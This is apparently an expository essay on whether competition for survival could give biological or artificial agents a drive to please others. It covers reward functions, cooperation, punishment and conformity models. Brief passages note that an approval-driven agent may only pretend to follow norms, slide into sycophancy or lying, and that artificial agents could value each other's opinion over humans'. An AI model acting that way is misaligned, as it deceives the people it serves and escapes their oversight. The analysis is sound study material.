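# Can competition for survival among many agents produce a drive to do what others want?

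## What does it mean for an agent to want what others want of it?

Most people care what others think of them. They follow rules of dress and manners that nobody enforces, help strangers they will never meet again, and feel ashamed of things no one saw. A social drive is the part of an agent's motivation that responds to other agents' presence, welfare or opinion. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts on it, whether a person, an animal or a computer program.

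Survival competition is one proposed origin of a drive to do what others want. In such competition, as in natural selection, agents that share a world persist or are copied according to how well they do relative to one another. If natural selection gave humans a wish to please, a similar process might do the same for artificial agents, which developers can copy, discard and set against one another. But "a wish to please" can mean several different things, some much easier to produce than others.

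### Selection and learning

Selection and learning both shape what an animal does. Over generations, selection makes heritable traits more common if they raise fitness, the expected number of copies or offspring an agent leaves. Learning changes what an animal does within its lifetime, as it finds out which actions turn out well.

The link between them is the reward function, the rule inside a learning agent that scores experiences as good or bad. Sweetness, for example, scores well and pain scores badly. The agent learns by trial and error to do what brings good scores, which computer scientists call reinforcement learning. In AI an engineer writes the reward function, but in animals it comes from evolution, as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out.

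*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) turned this link into a formal problem. It considers a learning agent, a range of environments, and a fitness function that assigns a number to each life history. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the agent the highest expected fitness when it learns from that reward throughout its life. The reward need not resemble fitness. In one experiment, a simulated animal lived for 75,000 time steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for each step it was not hungry. Drinking did not directly add fitness, but the animal could not eat while thirsty.

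Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave a reward of −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered too, because some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the animals did not eat often enough.

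Approval might contribute to survival as water does on this grid, adding no offspring directly but meriting a built-in reward because so much else depends on it. The experiment cannot show this, because its animals lived alone and the researchers found the best reward function by exhaustive search, not through competition in a population. It does show that selection for one thing can favour a liking for another, and at a fairly exact strength.

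The corners holding food and water changed from life to life, so no inherited score could encode the route between them. Each animal had to learn the route, and as it did, it came to value places and events that predicted reward. Singh and colleagues call the inherited scores primary reward and the learned values secondary reward. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make a brain-like AI safe, makes a similar distinction in *Social drives 1* between innate drives and desires. A desire, in his sense, is a learned idea that seems good as an end in itself, but it lasts only as long as it keeps predicting reward.

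An agent wants something intrinsically if it wants it for its own sake, and instrumentally if it wants it only because it leads to something else. Learned desires complicate this distinction because they feel intrinsic to the agent but depend, in the long run, on what they lead to.

Biologists also use the terms "ultimate" and "proximate" for explanations on the two timescales. Ultimate explanations concern why a behaviour exists, and proximate ones concern how it works (Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West, 2011, *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*). "She helped because she felt sorry for him" is a proximate explanation, "feeling sorry for others helped her ancestors survive and reproduce" is an ultimate one, and both can be true of the same act.

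### Five things that look alike

Conformity is the loosest of the words in this area. For social psychologists it means changing one's behaviour to match the responses of others. Students of cultural evolution want more: the chance of adopting a behaviour must exceed the share of people who already show it. Suppose six in ten people in an office take the stairs. A newcomer who copies a colleague at random takes the stairs with probability 0.6, and on the stricter definition, which applies from here on, that is mere copying. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* gives the usual formula:

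P(A) = x^f / (x^f + (1 − x)^f)

Here x is the share of people doing A and f is the strength of conformity. At f = 1 the newcomer copies each behaviour in proportion to how common it is. At f = 2 the probability of taking the stairs rises from 0.6 to about 0.69. Even at f = 1.1, everyone eventually adopts the more common behaviour.

The newcomer may copy because they think the lift is slow, or because they don't want to look lazy. *Social Influence* (Cialdini and Goldstein, 2004) reviews a distinction from the 1950s between informational conformity, which aims at being right, and normative conformity, which aims at approval. Norms divide similarly into beliefs about what people typically do and beliefs about what they typically approve of.

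Compliance is doing what another agent asks or is known to want, whatever the motive. A man who turns down his music when a neighbour asks has complied, whether he did it out of kindness or fear of the landlord.

*Cooperation* (Mathew, 2026) defines cooperation as an action in which an individual bears a cost to benefit others, such as helping a stranger carry a pram up the station steps. The action counts even if nobody asked for it or is watching. Cooperation is an evolutionary puzzle because a helper who bears a cost ought to leave fewer descendants than someone who only receives help. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) adds the condition that selection must favour the behaviour at least partly because it benefits the recipient. An elephant is therefore not cooperating with the beetles that feed on its dung. The condition is also useful for artificial agents, because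 agents in a crowded simulation can easily benefit one another by accident.

People often confuse sympathy with approval-seeking because both motives respond to other people's feelings. Byrnes distinguishes them by whether the other person is thinking about me. Sympathy makes a friend's pleasure pleasant to me and their suffering unpleasant, so it might move me to slip money anonymously to a friend in debt. I might then mention the gift at dinner out of approval-seeking, which makes a friend's good opinion of me pleasant. Byrnes calls the human version of approval-seeking "Approval Reward" and holds that it is innate.

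Sympathy and the wish for approval can conflict. Byrnes gives the example of slipping a harmless, perfect antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against the friend's wishes. Sympathy would motivate someone to do this, while the wish for approval would motivate them not to. A sympathetic agent wants others to be well off, which is not quite the same as wanting what they want.

### Three agents and some food

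An agent may do what others want because it calculates that this pays, because it has learned to value doing so, or because its reward function scores others' approval directly. The last possibility is an approval drive, and it has a simple form:

total reward = material reward + w × others' approval

The weight w is how much a unit of approval is worth to the agent in material terms. If w = 0, the agent values approval only for the material benefits it brings.

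Suppose an agent has three portions of food and can either keep them all or give one to a hungry neighbour. If others are watching, they approve of sharing (+1) and disapprove of keeping (−1), and they later repay a sharer with two portions. If nobody is watching, the agent gets neither approval nor repayment. Sharing therefore leaves the agent with four portions when watched and two when unwatched, while keeping always leaves it with three.

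A calculating agent has w = 0 and works out the consequences each time. Watched, it compares four with three and shares.

A trained agent also has w = 0, but it acts on learned values instead of calculating. Others watched it while it learned, and it came to value sharing at 4 and keeping at 3. Those values don't depend on whether anyone is watching, so it shares either way.

An approval-driven agent has w = 2. When it is watched, it scores sharing at 4 + 2 = 6 and keeping at 3 − 2 = 1, so it also shares.

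An onlooker therefore sees three generous agents and cannot tell why each is generous. Three changes to the situation help reveal their motives: removing the observer, moving the agent to a new group that disapproves of sharing and repays those who keep what they have, or having the old group still approve of sharing but stop repaying it.

| Situation | Calculating agent | Trained agent | Approval-driven agent |
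|---|---|---|---|
| Watched, approval pays | Shares (4 against 3) | Shares (4 against 3) | Shares (6 against 1) |
| No observer | Keeps (2 against 3) | Shares at first, then stops | Keeps (2 against 3), if only real approval counts |
| New group that disapproves of sharing | Keeps (2 against 5) | Shares at first, then stops | Keeps (0 against 7) |
| Approval stops paying | Keeps (2 against 3) | Shares at first, then stops | Goes on sharing (4 against 1) |

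How long "at first" lasts depends on how fast the agent learns. If each experience closes a tenth of the gap between the old value and the new result, the trained agent's value for sharing falls from 4 towards 2 and drops below 3 only after the seventh unrepaid gift, so a test with a single trial would miss the change.

Removing the observer separates the trained agent from the calculating one, but it does not reveal an approval drive, because an agent that cares only about actual approval has no reason to share when unobserved. The tester also cannot be sure that the agent believes it is alone. With these payoffs, a calculating agent should share whenever it thinks the chance of a hidden observer is above one half.

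Byrnes argues in *Social drives 2* that people get a faint version of the reward just from imagining a friend's reaction, so even someone certain of never being found out will feel some pull towards the norm, at least in the short term. In the example, if imagined approval has more than a quarter of the force of real approval, the approval-driven agent also shares when no one is watching.

We can identify an approval drive by observing what an agent does when approval no longer brings it other benefits. The calculating agent immediately stops doing what others want, and the trained agent stops after a while. The approval-driven agent continues as long as w is above 0.5, because 2 + w is then greater than 3 − w.

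Even a strong approval drive does not guarantee good conduct. If the agent could pretend to share, it would keep three portions and still get the approval. Similarly, Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) argue that a person moved only by reputation would be motivated only to appear to follow norms. They also describe another motive, a felt obligation to meet others' expectations without hope of reward, which they call a "sense of should". Byrnes lists sugar-coating, lying and sycophancy among the results of approval-seeking gone wrong.

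Felt obligation is close to norm internalisation, which means coming to value following a rule apart from any reward or punishment for it. *How we learn social norms* counts a norm as internalised when people follow it without surveillance, and even when those around them do not. The trained agent meets both criteria for seven gifts. But internalised norms in people are extremely hard to change and often last a lifetime, according to *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology in the evolution of human groups*. If Byrnes is right that desires fade once they stop predicting reward, something must sustain these norms. It could be imagined approval, or the norms could have become part of the reward function itself. It may not be possible to tell which from behaviour alone.

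Real people probably combine all of these. Approval can also teach norms. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have passed norms on since early in human history by acting as reinforcement and punishment. This requires approval to be rewarding already, either in itself or because food and help tend to come with it. Sympathy needs a separate test, because an agent whose reward function depended on its neighbour's hunger would keep sharing food indefinitely, even when nobody was watching. One way to detect sympathy is to have the watchers approve of something that feeds nobody.

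### Behaviour, motive and audience

Whether competition for survival produces a drive to do what others want is therefore three questions. The first is about behaviour, whether competing agents come to share and comply. The second is about motive, whether w rises above zero and stays there. The third is whose wishes that motive serves. "Others' approval" in the formula is a sum over individuals, each with a separate weight, and many of the weights may be zero. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy the norms of 17-year-olds and ignore those of 40-year-olds. Artificial agents that had come to value one another's opinion could similarly ignore ours.

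Researchers usually study the first question in social dilemmas, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, define these dilemmas using four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for the temptation to exploit a cooperator, and S for the "sucker" who is exploited. R must exceed both P and S, and 2R must exceed T + S, so that mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploitation. There must also be a reason to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. In their version, R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and S = 0, so each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, they get 1 each instead of 3.

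Real dilemmas unfold over many steps, so researchers study them with multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents by trial and error in a shared environment, each with its own reward. In the set-up of Leibo and colleagues, every agent treats the others as part of the environment, which keeps changing because they are learning too. In their game Gathering, two players collect apples worth one point each. A player can also fire a beam, which earns no points, but two hits remove the rival for a while and leave the player to collect apples alone. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less where apples were plentiful or removal was brief. Competition taught them when to be aggressive, but it could not have given them an approval drive, because the experimenters had fixed the reward at one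 point per apple, which holds w at zero however long the training runs. For w to change, reward functions have to vary from agent to agent, and the agents that do well have to pass theirs on.

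## When does competition for survival reward cooperation with rivals?

An inherited liking for approval can spread only if the behaviour it produces raises fitness. Much of that behaviour helps other agents, who are rivals in a competition. If agents meet at random and only once, those that help will lose to those that don't.

Suppose two agents meet and each decides whether to help the other. Helping lowers the helper's fitness by c and raises the recipient's by b. Let b = 3 and c = 1. If both help, each gains 3 − 1 = 2, and if neither helps, both get 0. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other gains 3. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma from the last section with every payoff lowered by one point, and refusing still leaves an agent one point better off whatever the other does.

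Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, works out what happens when many such agents meet at random and reproduce according to their payoffs. If i of the N agents are cooperators, the average payoffs are:

cooperator: b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c

defector: bi/(N − 1)

With 101 agents, 51 of them cooperators, a cooperator gets a payoff of 0.5 and a defector gets 1.53. This gap of 1.03 is the same for every mix, so the number of cooperators falls to zero. Everyone's payoff falls along the way, and the average drops from 2 when all cooperate to 0 when nobody does.

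### Five ways out

Kinship is one reason competition can reward helping a rival. A gene for helping can spread if the help reaches other carriers of the gene. W. D. Hamilton turned this into a rule in 1964. Helping spreads if rb > c, where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the loss to the helper, and r is their relatedness, the probability that they share a gene by descent. Full siblings have r = 1/2, so a benefit of 3 to a sibling counts as 1.5, which outweighs a loss of 1. Cousins have r = 1/8, so the same benefit counts as only 0.375. Help to a cousin must provide a benefit more than eight times the helper's loss to satisfy the rule.

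Kinship predicts who helps whom among humans, but *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* reports, in its review of earlier work, that people's networks of cooperation reach well beyond their families.

Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that unrelated individuals could cooperate if they met repeatedly. Robert Axelrod later ran computer tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and the winner was tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod and Hamilton applied the idea to biology in 1981.

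Let p be the chance that two agents meet again after each encounter, so that they meet 1/(1 − p) times on average. Two tit-for-tat players each earn 2 at every meeting. A defector who faces a tit-for-tat player earns 3 at the first meeting and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat players can therefore keep defectors out if 2/(1 − p) > 3, which means p > 1/3.

Reciprocity is harder to start, because a lone reciprocator among defectors loses 1 to each new partner and never meets another reciprocator. Under Nowak's stricter test, which assumes weak selection, a single newcomer has better than chance odds of taking over only if its strategy does better than the residents' when a third of the population uses the newcomer's strategy. In this example that requires p > 0.6, or an average of more than two and a half meetings instead of one and a half.

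Tit-for-tat also works badly when players make mistakes, since one accidental refusal can set off a long run of retaliation. A more generous version forgives a refusal with probability 1 − c/b, which is two-thirds here.

Reputation makes cooperation possible even between agents who will never meet again. In the model that Nowak and Karl Sigmund introduced in 1998, bystanders see who helps and tell others, and cooperators refuse to help known defectors. Let q be the chance of knowing another agent's record. Among cooperators, a defector gets help only from those who don't know its record, so its average payoff is 3(1 − q). A cooperator gets 2, so cooperation holds if q > 1/3.

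Bystanders need a rule for judging what they see, because someone who refuses to help a cheat can look like a cheat. In a simulation by Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006, *Stern-Judging*), selection and mutation produced a simple rule under which helping a good individual or refusing a bad one earns a good reputation, and refusing a good individual or helping a bad one earns a bad reputation. When cooperation depends on reputation, the opinions of third parties affect fitness, which they need not do when relatives help one another or two partners trade favours.

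Cooperators can also survive by living next to one another. Suppose each agent deals only with its neighbours in a network, and each time a cooperator helps a neighbour, the neighbour gains b and the cooperator loses c. Clusters of cooperators prosper if b/c exceeds the average number of neighbours, k. With b = 3 and c = 1, k must be below 3, as on a ring, where each agent has two neighbours.

Finally, groups can compete. In the model Nowak describes, individuals reproduce within their groups, and a group that reaches its maximum size splits in two while another group dies out. Defectors outbreed cooperators inside any mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often. If n is the maximum group size and m is the number of groups, cooperation can evolve when b/c > 1 + n/m, provided selection is weak and splits are rare. In the example, n must be less than twice m, so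 ten groups could have up to 19 members each.

| Mechanism | Condition | With b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kinship | r > c/b | Siblings qualify, cousins do not |
| Repeated meetings | p > c/b | Chance of meeting again above 1/3 |
| Reputation | q > c/b | Chance of knowing the other's record above 1/3 |
| Population structure | b/c > k | Fewer than 3 neighbours on average |
| Group competition | b/c > 1 + n/m | Maximum group size below twice the number of groups |

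Group competition is the most disputed of these as an account of human evolution. The model assumes that offspring stay in the group where they were born, but people often move between human groups. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, points out that hunter-gatherer groups seldom die out and take in many immigrants. Genetic differences between them are about as large as those between groups of chimpanzees, so group competition has difficulty explaining why humans became so much more cooperative than chimpanzees.

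### Assortment

The ratio c/b appears in the first three conditions in the table because it sets how much more often cooperators must be helped than defectors. Suppose cooperators receive help in a share x of their encounters and defectors in a share y. Cooperators do better if bx − c > by, or x − y > c/b, which is a third here.

Each of the three mechanisms creates that difference. Cooperators who track reputations always help each other but help a defector in only 1 − q of encounters, so the difference is q. Tit-for-tat players help a defector only at the first of 1/(1 − p) meetings, a share of 1 − p, so the difference is p. Among relatives, the difference is r.

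Biologists call this assortment: cooperators meet other cooperators, or at least receive cooperation, more often than chance would bring about. Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, argue that it underlies all the standard theories. They use a game in which each cooperator in a group of N pays c to add b to a pot, which the whole group then shares equally. Cooperators spread if

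e_C − e_D > cN/b − 1

where e_C is the average number of cooperators among a cooperator's partners, and e_D is the same number for a defector. In groups of six with b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator needs on average more than one extra cooperating partner.

Random grouping makes e_C and e_D equal, so cooperators lose in groups of six. They would win in groups of two, because each gets back 1.5 of the 3 it contributes, which is more than the 1 it gives up. But cooperators lose even in groups of two if each group contains exactly one cooperator, because every defector then has a cooperator for a partner and no cooperator does.

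The cooperators don't need to be related. Fletcher and Doebeli imagine bacteria with two different genes, A and B, each of which makes its carrier produce an enzyme that benefits its partner. An experimenter always pairs A carriers with B carriers and leaves the remaining bacteria, which produce nothing, to pair with each other. Both A and B spread, even though neither gene ever helps a copy of itself.

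Some biologists, including West, Griffin and Gardner, hold that genuinely self-sacrificing help can evolve only through benefits to relatives. Fletcher and Doebeli reply that this mistakes a way of counting fitness for a cause. Biologists can count benefits by who gives them or by who receives them, but either way, helpers must receive more help than non-helpers do for helping to evolve.

Artificial agents may have no family, but conditional behaviour such as tit-for-tat can create assortment even between strangers. If copies of one program dealt only with one another in a population of different programs, their relatedness (r) would be 1, and any help that added more to the recipient's fitness than it took from the helper's would spread.

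### Competing to be chosen

In the simplest models, agents must interact with whomever they meet. People can often leave, which gives cooperators another way to end up with each other. With partner choice, a bad partner loses the next opportunity to someone better, and nobody has to sacrifice anything to punish them.

Suppose two foragers can gather ten portions by working together. If one insists on keeping seven, the other can leave for someone who offers five, while a forager who gives away seven keeps only three when they could have had five elsewhere. As long as both can easily find equally good partners, offers settle near an even split. Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, argue that human fairness evolved through this kind of partner choice.

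Partner choice can also push generosity past an even split. *Competitive morality* (Roberts, 2013), a reply to Baumard and colleagues, argues that individuals invest strategically in behaviour that makes them desirable partners. If the best foragers choose the most generous companions, each candidate gains by being slightly more generous than its rivals, so the candidates compete to give others what they want.

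Social selection is natural selection that results from other individuals' choices. Randolph Nesse (2016), in *Social selection is a powerful explanation for prosociality*, compares it to the way mate choice produces extreme traits such as a peacock's tail. Social selection may reinforce itself. According to *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution*, choosing partners for a trait becomes more beneficial as the trait becomes more common, and having the trait becomes more beneficial as more individuals choose partners for it. Nesse considers social selection a more powerful explanation of human cooperation than competition between groups with different cultures, though the two can work together.

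Partner choice explains why people help those worth having as partners, but it explains less well why they help those with little to offer. Warneken (2013), in *From partner choice to equity*, makes this objection to Baumard and colleagues, noting that human fairness often favours people in need regardless of merit. A reputation for helping the needy might attract partners, but this explanation assumes that bystanders already value such help.

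Wrangham's more basic objection is that a strong, violent male whom nobody wants as a partner can still eat by taking the food that others find. Male lions eat from kills that females make, and aggressive male chimpanzees and baboons routinely force females to mate. Refusing to work with such a male does him little harm unless others can stop him from taking what he wants.

### Getting rid of bullies

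In *The moral consequences of social selection*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm describes hunter-gatherer bands that act together against bullies, thieves and cheats, killing them only as a last resort. He proposes that once early humans began to keep order by moral means, their judgements changed the course of natural selection. Individuals who could control themselves avoided these penalties, and Boehm thinks conscience is what gives people this self-control.

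Wrangham builds on this to explain why humans seem so tame. He distinguishes reactive aggression, which is impulsive, from proactive aggression, which is planned. On his account, language allowed weaker men to agree to kill a violent leader and to choose a moment when he could not fight back. Over many generations, such executions would have removed hot-tempered men and made the species more docile. This is one version of the self-domestication hypothesis, which holds that humans were domesticated by other humans, much as wolves were domesticated into dogs.

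The anatomical evidence that humans went through something like domestication is fairly good. Compared with their wild ancestors, domesticated mammals tend to have smaller bodies, shorter faces with smaller teeth, less difference between the sexes and smaller brains. When breeders selected silver foxes and mink for docility alone, other features of domesticated animals appeared. Human fossils show all four changes, although brains shrank only towards the end of the last ice age and researchers dispute what the shrinkage means. The earliest known members of our lineage, who lived at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco about 315,000 years ago, already had short faces and small teeth.

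Human behaviour also fits the self-domestication hypothesis. According to Wrangham, aggressive conflict within groups is a hundred to a thousand times rarer among humans than among wild chimpanzees and bonobos. He also cites evidence that gene variants associated with self-domestication occur in modern humans but not in Neanderthals or Denisovans. In *Survival of the Friendliest*, Hare (2017) argues from fossils, child development, neurobiology and comparisons with other animals that selection favoured friendliness within the group over aggression.

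The case for execution as the cause is weaker. Observers have recorded capital punishment among mobile hunter-gatherers on every inhabited continent, and aggressive bullies are common victims. But the custom tends to vanish soon after outsiders arrive, so nobody knows how often executions happened, or whether that was often enough to be the cause. Wrangham's account also depends on *Homo sapiens* having had much better language than Neanderthals, which is hotly debated. He prefers his account partly because the alternatives do not explain what stopped the strongest fighters, or why only one human species changed.

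He also concedes that the anatomical changes could be separate adaptations unrelated to aggression. Domesticated species differ unpredictably in which features they show, and biologists are not sure what produces the combination.

Even if Wrangham is right, docility is very different from a wish to please. Selection against reactive aggression favours people who control their temper, but it does not remove planned aggression, because the executioners rely on it. A person could survive in such a band by being calm and careful, without caring what the others thought.

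### Who pays for punishment?

Punishment can make selfishness unprofitable, but someone has to impose it. In a group of ten where each contribution costs 1 and produces 3, shared equally, a contributor gets back only 0.3, so not contributing gains 0.7. If each of the nine others fines a non-contributor 0.1, that member loses 0.9 and would have done better to contribute.

Suppose that imposing a fine costs the punisher 0.05. A member who contributes but never punishes saves this money and still enjoys the benefits of an orderly group. If one member does this, the fines add up to 0.8, which is still enough to deter shirking. If two do, the fines fall to 0.7 and no longer exceed the gain from shirking. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that punishers provide a public good, which members who cooperate but do not punish can exploit. The group could punish those members too, but someone would have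 to pay for that, and members could again leave it to others.

Punishing takes less from each punisher when several act together, and a planned ambush carries little risk for the attackers. Punishers can also refuse to help the target. With b = 3 and c = 1, this saves the refuser 1 and deprives the target of 3, and under stern-judging it even improves the refuser's reputation. Punishers also lose less when punishment works, because nobody needs to be fined in a group where everyone contributes. Henrich and Boyd argue that a weak tendency to copy the majority can then be enough to keep people punishing.

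Researchers disagree about whether punishment can start the evolution of cooperation. Nowak wrote in 2006 that punishment was not a mechanism for this in its own right, because every model of it until then relied on something else, such as reputation or group competition. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues argue in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (2015) that punishment can evolve without competition between groups, because it benefits the individuals who punish.

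Once punishment is established, it can enforce far more than cooperation. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) show that any behaviour can be stable if it costs less than the punishment for avoiding it. This requires only that people punish anyone who avoids the behaviour and anyone who fails to punish.

Suppose the group of ten expects each member to burn a portion of food every day. Whoever burns it loses 1, and nobody benefits. If each of the nine others fines a refuser 0.2, the refuser loses 1.8, so everyone burns the food. Members also fine anyone who fails to fine a refuser, so everyone enforces the custom. All ten would be better off without it, but anyone who gives it up alone loses 0.8 a day more than those who keep it. Selection in this group therefore favours people who burn their food.

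Competition between groups might eventually remove such a custom, since a group that burns its food should do worse than one that eats it. But this happens only as fast as groups replace or imitate one another, and a custom that harms a group only slightly could last a very long time.

Enforcement therefore selects for doing what others demand. This tendency looks like kindness when the demand is to share meat, but it does harm when the demand is to burn food or drive out a neighbour. In either case, an agent does well by working out what others will punish and avoiding it. This is compliance in the sense of the last section. It could come from fear, habit or a wish for approval, and the fines would be the same for all three.

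Boyd and Richerson's argument holds even if the enforcers are few or unfair, as long as their penalties harm an agent more than obeying would. Agents selected this way would come to heed whoever could hurt or reward them and could safely ignore everyone else.

### When exploitation pays

Anonymity undermines reputation. Among cooperators who know others' records half the time, a defector in the b = 3 game gets 1.5 per encounter, while a cooperator gets 2. If they know others' records only a fifth of the time, the defector gets 2.4 and defection spreads. An agent that can take a new name after each theft brings q, the chance that others know its record, close to zero, however carefully they keep records.

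Rarely meeting the same partner again undermines reciprocity in the same way. A defector who always moves on collects 3 from each new partner and leaves before they can retaliate. Smaller benefits also raise the threshold, c/b, that p or q must exceed. If helping takes 1 from the helper and gives the recipient only 1.5, the threshold is two thirds.

Large gaps in power are harder to fix, because better records and longer relationships do not help someone who cannot act on them. Suppose a strong agent can take 3 from the others in each round, and each victim can inflict a loss of 0.5 in return. Seven victims must then retaliate together to make theft unprofitable, because six would only cancel the gain. A stronger agent, or one that can keep its victims from communicating, can go on stealing.

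Under such conditions the weak may evolve to give in. *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions* adds a cost for mutual defection to the usual game, such as the time and energy two animals waste when neither yields. If this cost is 2 in the b = 3 game, an agent facing a defector loses 1 by giving way and 2 by standing firm. The population is then stable at half cooperators and half defectors, even with random pairing and no reputations. The paper classes this arrangement as parasitism because the agent that benefits drives it.

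## When does it pay to copy the majority or accept others' guidance?

An agent may do what others want simply because they can help or harm it. But it can also benefit from what they know. A young rat that eats what its elders eat avoids most of the poisons around it, whether or not the elders care what it eats. An agent can therefore come to copy others or follow their advice even if they never reward or punish it.

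### Copying when others have done the work

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, asked what happens to a population when copying can evolve. He invented an animal called the snerdwump, which has two possible behaviours and an environment with two possible states. Suppose the behaviour that suits the current state adds 10 to fitness and the other subtracts 10. Individual learners investigate the environment and always find the right behaviour, but the energy and danger involved reduce their fitness by 4, for a net gain of 6. Social learners avoid this loss by copying a random member of the previous generation. Each generation has a 10% chance of a disturbance, after which either state is equally likely.

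A lone copier among individual learners gains more than they do. The animal it copies was right a generation ago, and nine times in ten there has been no disturbance since, so the copier gets the full 10. After a disturbance, it is right half the time and gains nothing on average. Its expected gain is therefore 9, compared with the learners' 6, so copying spreads.

As copying spreads, more copiers copy other copiers, and their information gets older. Let s be the share of copiers and u the chance of a disturbance. A copier's information is t generations old with probability s^(t−1)(1 − s), and there has been no disturbance in that time with probability (1 − u)^t. Adding up all the possible ages gives

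copier's gain = 10(1 − s)(1 − u) / (1 − s(1 − u))

A copier gains 8.2 when half the population copies and 4.7 when nine in ten do. Copying stops spreading when five in six animals copy, because copiers then gain 6, the same as individual learners. Every animal also gained 6 before copying appeared, so the population ends up no better off, even though copying benefits each animal that takes it up early. This result is known as Rogers's paradox.

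*Why does individual learning endure when crowds are wiser?* (2020) traces the paradox to one assumption, that an individual learner does equally well no matter how many others learn individually. Individual learners therefore always get 6, and copying spreads until copiers also get 6, so the average has to return to 6.

*The forces at hand* (2026) describes simulated agents whose reliance on social information could evolve. Within the population, agents that relied on it more tended to be fitter. But a population that relied on it completely had an average fitness of 16.8, compared with 19.8 for one that did not use it, because no agent was discovering anything new to copy.

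*Critical Social Learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) proposes a solution to the paradox. A critical learner copies first, checks whether the behaviour works, and investigates for itself only if it doesn't. If every snerdwump did this, a copied behaviour would fail only one time in twenty, when a disturbance had changed the state. Investigating would reduce the gain by an average of 0.2, leaving 9.8 minus the loss from checking. The population would be better off than before as long as a check reduced the gain by less than 3.8.

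*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI models, counting training on other models' output as social learning. Checking helps in either case because it brings in new information from the world, while copying only passes on what somebody already found.

### Following the majority

A snerdwump copies one animal at random, but it could look at several and follow the majority. Boyd and Richerson proposed the standard rule for this in 1985, and *Model 5*, a tutorial on cultural evolution, derives it step by step. Each newcomer observes three random people. The newcomer does A if all three do, and doesn't if none do. If two of the three do A, an unbiased copier adopts it with probability 2/3 and a conformist with probability 2/3 + D/3. If only one does, the probabilities are 1/3 and 1/3 − D/3. D is the strength of conformity, like f in the earlier formula, but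 it runs from 0 for unbiased copying to 1 for always following the majority of the three.

If p is the share of the population doing A, the share in the next generation is

p' = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)(2/3 + D/3) + 3p(1 − p)²(1/3 − D/3)

which simplifies to

p' = p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The last factor is positive when most people do A and negative when most do not, so the more common behaviour always gains.

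Suppose 60% of the households in a valley store grain in jars, the rest use baskets, and D = 0.5. The share using jars in the next generation is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.624. In a neighbouring valley, only 40% start with jars.

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jars, first valley | 60% | 62.4% | 65.3% | 68.8% | 77.3% | 96.7% |
| Jars, second valley | 40% | 37.6% | 34.7% | 31.2% | 22.7% | 3.3% |

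Each valley becomes nearly uniform and the two grow apart, although jars are no better than baskets. The difference can also survive migration. Suppose 5% of the people in each valley move to the other in every generation. With unbiased copying, the gap shrinks by a tenth per generation, from 20 percentage points to 7 after ten generations. With D = 0.5, the gap grows instead, until about 87% of households use jars in one valley and 13% in the other.

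*The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences* (Henrich and Boyd, 1998) suggests that copying the majority helps explain why neighbouring peoples stay different. Before 1820, the Nuer and the Dinka lived side by side in southern Sudan and used the same technology, but the Dinka often ate beef while the Nuer rarely slaughtered their cattle. The Nuer then conquered Dinka land and lived there for more than a century without becoming Dinka, though many of the conquered Dinka took up Nuer practices. The land therefore cannot explain the difference. Henrich and Boyd acknowledge that punishment of people who break with custom can explain it as well as conformity can.

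### Would selection favour conformity?

Copying the majority helps when most people are right. If 70% of a population has the right behaviour, someone who copies one random person is right 70% of the time, and someone who copies the majority of three random people is right 78.4% of the time. But if only 30% have it, copying the majority lowers the chance of being right from 30% to 21.6%. John Tooby, an evolutionary psychologist, therefore objected that conformity would do harm in a changing world, because the old behaviour is still common just after a change and conformists would keep it going.

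Henrich and Boyd tested this with 152 simulations in which environments varied from place to place and over time. Each agent inherited one of 20 levels of reliance on copying and one of 20 levels of D. At the start, 99.99% of agents relied entirely on their own learning. In each generation, the agents copied and learned for themselves, some migrated, and those with the wrong behaviour were less likely to survive. Each simulation lasted 300,000 generations.

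Conformity evolved under a wide range of conditions. When the environment changed in 2% of generations, agents came to copy about two thirds of the time, and D rose almost to 1. When it changed in 30% of generations, they copied only a fifth of the time, but they still usually followed the majority when they did, with D above 0.8. D collapsed only when the environment changed in more than about 40% of generations. It was also lower when there was no migration, or when an agent's own learning was close to useless or close to perfect. Conformity survives change in this model because agents also learn for themselves, which moves the majority back towards the right behaviour.

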